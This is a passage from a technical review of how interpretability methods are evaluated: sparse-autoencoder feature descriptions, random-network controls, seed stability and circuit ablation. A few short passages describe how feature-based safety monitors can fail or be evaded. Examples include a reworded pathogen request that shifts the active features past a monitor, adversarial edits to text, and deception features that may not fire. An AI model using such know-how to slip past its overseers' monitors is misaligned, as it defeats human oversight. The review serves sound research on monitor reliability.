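Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks on inactive excerpts were in random places instead, the rule would get 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of where they are, got 0.969.

Chen found little sign that the models relied on the ninth token, but very few excerpts could have revealed such reliance. A separate test with one scorer did not show that such cues change which features rank highest. The main problem is that nobody can interpret a score of 0.838 without knowing what a scorer could get by ignoring the description.

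Chen recommends reporting that figure next to the score and cutting excerpts at random, so that the strongest activation can be anywhere in the excerpt. On excerpts cut this way, Llama 3.1 8B got a simulation score of 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with descriptions shuffled between features, so the content of the descriptions did improve its simulations.

### A base-rate example

Tests usually contain a much larger share of active excerpts than ordinary text does, which can make a description look far more precise than it is. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compared methods on 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature.

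Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, and a scorer using its description is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive tokens. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the results would be:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Scorer answers yes | 950 | 49,950 |
| Scorer answers no | 50 | 949,050 |

The scorer flags 50,900 tokens, but the feature is active on only 950 of them, about 2%. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the same scorer would flag 95 active tokens and 5 inactive ones, so 95% of the flagged tokens would be active.

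In general, let p be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, t the share of active tokens that the scorer flags, and e the share of inactive tokens that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flagged tokens that are active = pt / (pt + (1 − p)e)

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on e. Catching the other 50 active tokens would hardly change the 2%. For half of the flagged tokens to be active, the scorer could flag at most about one in 1,050 inactive tokens, instead of one in 20. Many features are rarer than this one. If the feature were active on 0.01% of tokens, only about 0.2% of the flagged tokens would be active.

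The description could still be useful, since the feature is about 19 times as likely to be active on a flagged token as on a random one. But "95% accurate" does not mean that the feature is active 95% of the time when its description fits. The same caution applies to the 95% detection figure from the company Goodfire, discussed later in the dispute over readable neurons.

### Testing descriptions on new texts

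Another way to find out whether a feature is active when its description fits is to write new texts that fit it. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, include this as one of four tests:

- Clarity: A language model writes texts from the description. The score is |2q − 1|, where q is the share of pairs in which the feature is more active on one of these texts than on a random text. If q is 0.9, the score is 0.8.
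- Responsiveness: A language model rates whether real texts express the described concept. The same formula compares activations on texts that clearly do with activations on texts that don't.
- Purity: Researchers rank those real texts by activation and calculate the average precision, which is 1 if every text with the concept ranks above every text without it.
- Faithfulness: Researchers change the feature's activation and check how often the model's output expresses the concept. If this share is R₀ with the feature at zero and R at its highest, the score is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if R is lower than R₀. This is a narrower use of the word than Jacovi and Goldberg's.

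A single score isn't enough to judge a description. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts that a language model wrote about belts did not activate the feature much, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were still high because the description was close to the real pattern.

Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random units of each kind from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with these average scores:

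| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features of a 16,000-feature SAE | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features of a 65,000-feature SAE | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The SAE features were purer than the neurons, but their descriptions had lower clarity. The larger SAE did worse than the smaller one on every test. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that larger SAEs scored higher and that SAE features scored well above neurons. The different tests may explain the disagreement. Making a description slightly too broad hardly lowers its score for detection on random excerpts, but it does lower its clarity score. A larger SAE may also have narrower features, which are harder to describe exactly.

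The low faithfulness scores suggest that a description of what activates a unit is a poor guide to how the unit affects the output. A feature can also have an effect that is easy to describe even when the texts that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature, which makes the model produce words about reputation.

Puri and colleagues also looked at neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions already had simulation scores. The 10% with the best scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and their purity was worse. This is fairly direct evidence against relying on simulation scores alone, though it comes from one set of descriptions and a language model did the rating.

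### Features that miss cases

A low clarity score can mean that the description is wrong or that the feature doesn't respond to everything it seems to be about. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two by leaving out the description. They show a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar texts. Then they calculate:

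sensitivity = new texts that activate the feature / all new texts

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and only 23 (about 2%) were active on a fifth or fewer. However, the usual scores did not identify these features.

The new texts might have failed to activate the features because they were not similar enough to the real examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues took 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature and mixed them with real examples and unrelated texts. Human judges who did not know which were which called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. So most of the failures seem to be due to the features rather than the texts.

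One possible cause is feature absorption. An SAE may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Because training rewards using few features at once, the mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra texts, where only the algebra feature activates. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the mathematics feature would not notice the gap. The same problem would be serious if people monitored a model using a feature for harmful requests.

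Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages may be too high because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often stopped responding when the text was shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

### Descriptions that fit too much

Most tests use random texts as their inactive examples, which are easy to reject. A description like "the word 'return'" will look precise if none of the inactive texts contain "return". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma et al., 2025) instead searches for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. It argues that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and that these harder examples are better at proving them wrong.

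Tests like this are especially necessary for features said to represent abstract behaviour. A feature that is much more active on step-by-step solutions than on encyclopedia articles might respond to reasoning, or just to words common in solutions, such as "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a behaviour can take many forms but always comes with the same few words. In that case, favouring sparsity in an SAE can preserve the word cue and suppress the rest of the signal. A simple check would be to add "therefore" to texts without any reasoning, and to remove such words from texts that contain it.

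Someone could also deliberately edit a text to change which features are active. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies how robust SAE concepts are to such adversarial inputs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites the published version of that paper for the finding that SAE features are sensitive to small changes in the input. A description could therefore pass every test on ordinary text and still be unreliable for monitoring people who want to avoid detection.

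A description can also be accurate without identifying its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined the descriptions that researchers had written by hand for 722 features from two models. The researchers had used only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The description "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Some of these had notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", so they did not all respond to the same texts.

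McCann measures how much a description narrows down the choice. Picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits of information. If c features share a description, log₂ c bits are still missing after someone reads it. So, on average:

information in a description = log₂ N − average of log₂ c

With eight features and four descriptions that cover two features each, this gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits. For the 722 features, it gives 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to guessing among about seven features.

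Some of this overlap is harmless, because a model may track plural nouns in several layers and two models can both have features for them. The most common descriptions nearly all concern grammar, especially singular and plural, so the researchers had not described a broad sample. McCann expects automatic descriptions to overlap even more often but has not tested this.

McCann's proposed solution, discrimination scoring, compares each feature with others often active on the same texts. For each pair, a judge reads one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and rates how well the first feature's description fits each text. The score is the share of cases in which the text that activates the first feature gets the higher rating. If both features are described as "plural nouns", the judge should be right only about half the time. A more specific description,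 such as "plural nouns in algebra", could score higher. McCann has not run this test, which would need roughly 32 times as many judgments as ordinary detection.

### Descriptions that change with the texts

Researchers can also get a different description of the same unit by using a different dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in BERT, an older language model from Google. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

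Any one of these datasets would have suggested a clear description. Annotators examined sets of the top ten sentences for 25 such units and found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But the patterns usually did not carry over from one dataset to another, and the units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar activations to sentences from the same dataset or on the same subject. The ten sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, even if the direction has no general meaning. The annotators found patterns just as often for random directions, in 82% of sets. As McCann notes, Heap and colleagues later found that descriptions score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones (see the next section).

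The result is weaker evidence about the neurons inside MLPs. Bolukbasi and colleagues call their units neurons, but these are single numbers in BERT's final output for a marker at the start of each sentence. As with numbers in the residual stream, there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. The warning about datasets applies to both kinds of unit.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that description scores have a similar problem. They tested SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. To see whether each feature kept its score, they used the intraclass correlation:

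ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score on one run is almost no help in predicting its score on the next. With a new random sample of active excerpts from the same dataset, the ICC for simulation was −0.02 for Pythia and −0.05 for Apertus (estimates can fall slightly below zero). For detection, it was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus.

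Rewording the descriptions mattered much less for these two tests, with values between 0.82 and 0.93. For fuzzing, the values were only 0.24 and 0.27. These low values are hard to reconcile with the idea that fuzzing measures whether a description's meaning is right, even though fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

Average scores can hide this variation. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four datasets, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. The differences between SAE designs were also smaller than the combined effect of the dataset, the sample, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test on several random samples and reporting how much the scores change. This is especially important when picking out a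 few features, since the top ten may differ between samples.

### Scoring features without descriptions

Some of these problems come from the descriptions rather than the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, think a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a sentence. In their intruder detection test, a person or language model reads five excerpts. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The score is how often the judge picks the intruder, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

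People were right 65% of the time on 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model, and 78% of the time with excerpts from the top tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. These people were the researchers themselves, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

In another version, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. When four excerpts came from the top tenth of activations and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If most features only indicated whether one concept was present, differences in strength should not have helped. A description such as "plural nouns" leaves out the information that the strength of activation carries.

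Intruder detection cannot reveal cases where a feature should be active but isn't, because the four matching excerpts all come from texts on which the feature is active. It also produces no written descriptions, which people need to search through a million features.

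## Controls: random networks, random directions and repeated training

A control is a comparison case in which the claimed structure should be absent. Suppose a method finds features in a trained language model, and 80% of them pass the tests of their descriptions. If the method also gets 80% on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, the score is not evidence that the trained model has learned meaningful features.

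Researchers used random networks as a control in work on image models before SAEs became common. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones and found that some of these maps still looked plausible.

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label, such as 7 for "dog" and 3 for "run". A probe can only learn these labels by memorising which word has which. If a probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 5 points, the probe's selectivity.

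*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. The paper argues that saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches can all produce similar false discoveries. Correcting for the number of tests eliminated the false matches in the salmon, but that correction isn't always enough in interpretability, because a random network can score far above chance every time.

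### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
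- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token appeared, so that it could not recognise any word

They expected only the last version to fail completely. For each SAE, they took 100 features, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing (judging whether the marked tokens fit the description). In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version that could not recognise words scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

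The features differed, though. Many from the random networks responded to a single word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature was active on "trainers", whether the text was about sports shoes or tennis coaches. In the trained model, one feature was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference using entropy. If p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on a given token, then:

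entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random networks. The version that could not recognise words also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of meaning. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. The average description score did not show this difference.

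### What random networks keep from the text

One could reply that random networks still contain a lot of structure, and that SAEs correctly detect it. A random network usually gives "trainers" a recognisable pattern of activation, so describing a feature as "the word 'trainers'" may be accurate. Heap and colleagues make this point themselves.

Some simple algebra shows why the structure survives. Suppose the input to a layer is 2A + B, where A and B are the directions of two features. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

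W(2A + B) = 2(WA) + WB

The output is still a sum of two features with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU, and found signs that these networks can make data easier to write as a sum of a few features. They don't know which effect matters more in a transformer.

Language may be especially prone to this. Words such as "serendipitous" are rare and have a specific meaning, so a text is a sparse collection of meaningful items before any network processes it. Useful chess concepts don't have to be rare, and Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They also point out that when Bricken and colleagues tested a one-layer language model, description scores clearly separated trained networks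 from random ones.

This reply defends the descriptions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a model has learned. If a feature for "trainers" exists before training, finding it teaches us about English spelling, not about what the model knows about shoes. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs succeed on trained models, not that they fail.

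### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another kind of control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The features have fixed random directions, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
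- **Frozen encoder:** Fixed random weights determine which texts activate each feature. Only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and got these results:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
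| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains. Guessing would score 0.5 on predicting concepts. In the editing test, researchers might try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. The score averages success in changing the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

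Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their controls "match" fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best control for each test, and no single control did best on all of them. In the full results, which cover several layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

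The control that did best overall is also less random than it sounds, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a learned direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, concept prediction fell only slightly further, to 0.64, and editing fell to 0.68.

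The frozen encoder is the strictest control for descriptions, because a description is about which texts activate a feature, and the other two versions can learn this. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had a description score above 0.7.

On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs got editing scores between 0.51 and 0.53, and the controls got between 0.48 and 0.52. These scores are close, but probably because none of the edits did much. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, the average of complete failure on the target fact and complete success on the others. One control that explained none of the variance still got 0.485.

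Even so, the main criticism of the tests is still valid. An SAE with random directions scored 0.69 at predicting concepts, so most of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing does not depend on learning the right directions. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is more direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features, although real features are unlikely to be independent random directions.

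Researchers can also test random directions in the trained model without an SAE, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with BERT. Comparing the chosen neurons or features with them shows whether the chosen ones are different. Goodfire used random directions as a baseline for its neuron descriptions.

### Comparing a score with many controls

One random network may have an unusually high or low score, so it is better to test many. Suppose a probe predicts whether film reviews are positive, and guessing would be right half the time. Researchers train the same kind of probe on 20 random networks and get these invented results:

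| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of random networks | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If the probe gets 0.76 on the trained model, it is far better than guessing, but six of the random networks did at least as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends calculating a p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do at least this well:

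p = (1 + number of controls with at least the same score) / (1 + number of controls)

Here p is 7/21, or 0.33, so the result gives little reason to think that training helped. If the probe got 0.84 instead, p would be 1/21, or about 0.05, the lowest value possible with 20 controls. The size of the improvement matters too. The probe beats guessing by 0.34 but beats the average random network by only 0.10, which is the better estimate of what training added.

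The controls have to go through the same selection as the real result. If researchers try 32 layers and report the best one, they should also take the best of 32 layers from each random network. 100 features from one random network count as one control network, not 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to BERT with 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it is available from the individual words.

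The paper also repeated an experiment on whether a language model has a map of the world. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict a place's location fairly well from the word embeddings alone, with an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they add or preserve some geographic information. But the embeddings, which are also trained, already contained much of this information.

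### Training again with a different seed

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, training it again should give roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs.

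To count shared features, researchers pair up the features from two SAEs and measure how similar each pair is. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which builds on this work, counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both match the same partner, with cosines above 0.7. Random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach that similarity, so 30% overlap is far above chance. Still, most of the features in one published dictionary might be missing from the next. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's true features.

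Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 for top-k SAEs on a language model, using the one-to-one pairing of features that makes this average highest. That average is hard to compare with the 30%. If four pairs have cosines of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.80, but only half of the features pass a threshold of 0.7.

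Researchers also disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that top-k SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues favour top-k, partly because it matched the true features in a test on artificial data with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But they had set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. In another artificial test, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, top-k recovered 98.4% of the features with k at 20 but only 23.4% with k at 50.

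High agreement can also be misleading if the SAEs start from the same weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of a design called the archetypal SAE to these shared starting weights. This is plausible given a result from Korznikov and colleagues. After 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Two SAEs with the same starting directions might therefore agree because their directions haven't moved very far.

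On the other hand, a feature can fail to reappear even though the new SAE has found the same information. Suppose one SAE has three features at right angles, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets cover the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that, in artificial data, SAEs recovered the right space without recovering the individual features. Such a result supports studying the features as a group, but gives less support for naming each one.

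### Two decompositions of one activation

Even a single SAE dictionary can offer several explanations of the same activation. Suppose it contains three features with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), and the activation is (1.6, 0.8). Then:

- 1 × A + 1 × B = (1.6, 0.8)
- 1.6 × A + 0.8 × C = (1.6, 0.8)

Both reconstructions are perfect and use two features. If B means "contracts" and C means "payments", the text is about contracts under one explanation and about payments under the other. A penalty on total activation would favor A and B, whose activations add up to 2 rather than 2.4, but a rule that only counts active features would score the two explanations equally. The encoder will output one of them, which isn't necessarily the right one.

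Song and colleagues use a theorem that gives conditions under which this can't happen. One condition is that no two different combinations of at most k features in a dictionary give the same activation. The example fails this condition because A, B and C all lie in one plane. With enough suitable data and perfect reconstruction, any two dictionaries that meet the condition must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem shows that a unique answer is possible in principle but does not guarantee one in practice.

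### Small changes to the text

A useful explanation should also hold when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the most active features were about workplace culture instead, so a safety monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

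They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, using the Jaccard index:

J = features in both lists / features in either list

If two lists of 20 features share 12, they contain 28 distinct features, so J is 12/28, or 0.43. The tests covered SAEs and transcoders for five language models. Replacing one word with a synonym gave an average J across layers of 0.37 to 0.79, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average J ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, so roughly 5 to 14 features stayed. Other rewordings could have even larger effects.

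Flaws in the SAEs explain only part of this. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. If the model treats two sentences differently, its features should differ too. A feature for a particular word should also switch off when that word is removed. It would be fairer to measure how much the model's own activations change and look for cases where the features change much more.

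Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE for GPT-2 to handle such changes, which cut their upper bound on the error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay the same. This is a serious weakness in a monitor that people may try to evade, whether it comes from the SAE or the model.

### What passing a control leaves open

Each control rules out a particular way of getting a good result by accident.

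| Control | What passing it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Training contributed to the result | The model may have learned only simple facts about words |
| Random labels | The probe is not just memorising | The model may not use the information |
| Random directions | The chosen units are special in some way | Their descriptions may be wrong |
| Another seed | The feature does not depend on one set of starting weights | It may have no clear meaning |
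| Reworded text | The feature does not depend on one exact wording | It may respond to the topic instead of the claimed concept |

For example, a feature described as "deception" might outperform every random network, reappear with each new seed and stay active when someone rewords the text. It could still be a feature for crime stories, since a trained model would learn such a feature and a random network would not. To show that it responds to deception, researchers would have to test it on crime stories without deception and on deception in texts unrelated to crime. Even then, the model might not use the feature when the model itself deceives someone.

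## Experiments that change the model's internal state

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing activations while the model processes a text and measuring the effect on the output. These experiments give better evidence about causes than observation alone, but the results depend on what replaces the original activation and on how the rest of the model is affected by the change.

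### Four ways to intervene

A model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They usually measure performance by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference might be 4, for example.

In an ablation, researchers remove one component's contribution. For example, they might set an attention head's output to zero (each attention layer has several heads, which move information separately). If the difference falls from 4 to 1, the head mattered for this prompt. Instead of zero, they can use the head's average output over many texts or its output on another prompt.

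Using the output from another prompt is a form of patching. The second prompt might be the same sentence with "Mary gave an apple to" at the end, for which the difference is −4. Patching can go in either direction, and Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain what each direction measures:

- Copying the head's activation from the second prompt into the first tests necessity, or how much of the behaviour the model loses without the original activation. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3.
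- Copying it from the first prompt into the second tests sufficiency, or how much of the behaviour the original activation brings back by itself. If the difference rises from −4 to −3, the effect is 1.

A head can be necessary without being sufficient, as when a behavior requires two heads together, or sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two heads is enough.

In steering, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is the strength. If adding a "French" direction makes the model answer in French, the direction is sufficient to change the language at that strength. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to choose a language, or that steering works better than asking for French in the prompt.

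An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so if the algorithm used the carry from 30 + 47 when adding 17 + 25, it would answer 32 instead of 42. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25, and checks whether the model also answers 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

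All four methods also need a test of specificity, because researchers can mistake general damage for a discovery. Ablating a model's whole first layer would probably ruin its answers about Mary and John, but it would ruin nearly everything else too.

### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep it and ablate everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score the result like this:

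faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(model) − M(nothing))

M measures performance, such as the difference between two names' scores. M(nothing) is the value of M with every component ablated. This is one narrow way to measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the model with all components ablated to zero scores 0.5, and the circuit scores 3.3. The circuit's faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 80%. If researchers instead replace the ablated activations with their averages, the fully ablated model might score 2.0 and the circuit 2.6. Faithfulness would then be 0.6/2.0, or 30%, although the circuit and the model are the same. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

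Mueller and colleagues use activations from a second prompt because the component really takes these values. But the second prompt then partly defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to score the right name above the random one, which is easier than identifying who received the apple.

A faithful circuit can still leave out components the model uses or include ones it doesn't need. In their 2023 study of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their circuit for completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, then check whether the two still perform similarly. A circuit is minimal if removing any component changes its performance, at least once certain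 others are gone.

The made-up XOR network from the theory section shows why both matter. The circuit with n₁ and n₂ is perfectly faithful, and it is minimal because removing either neuron produces wrong answers. But it is incomplete, because removing both neurons leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full network still gets every answer right using n₃ and n₄. A full test of completeness would try every possible set of components. A circuit with 20 components has more than a million such sets, so researchers can only try some of them.

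### Components that repair the damage

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if another one takes over. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score for "Mary", and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the main head is off. Ablating the main head lowers the score by only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small. They called the heads that copy the right name to the output "name movers". Other heads took on this role only after the researchers ablated the main ones. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer can cause later layers to compensate, which they called the Hydra effect.

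In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which would suggest that the backups matter more. They then repeated the test while holding some later components at their original values, so these could not compensate. The effects became 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups. In the invented example, holding the backup at zero would likewise show the main head's full effect of 3.

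Researchers rarely know in advance which components are backups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of which components to change and which to hold fixed. This seems better than testing heads one at a time, but it puts the model in an artificial state, because a backup would normally respond when the main head is off.

### Circuits that serve every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity on six tasks and five models. For each prompt, they picked the 10% of components that seemed to matter most. They defined a task's circuit as the components picked for at least half of its prompts. Removing any part of a network can hurt it, so they compared the damage from ablating each circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components.

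When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across prompts. With the main method, a task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components picked for a prompt. Ablating the circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set of components. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits mostly shared the same MLP blocks, which the model seems to need for everything.

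Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the task's circuit covered a median of only about 4% of the neurons picked for a prompt. So neither kind of circuit was both specific to a task and accurate for most examples of it.

The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the main method's circuits for two different tasks. Differences between two published circuits might therefore come more from the methods used to find them than from the model.

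Vaidyanathan and colleagues build specificity into a score they call net. They divide the performance a task loses when they patch its circuit by the performance it loses when they patch every candidate component, then subtract the average damage to other tasks. If patching the addition circuit removes 90% of the performance on addition, 70% on grammar and 50% on names, its net score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

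### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

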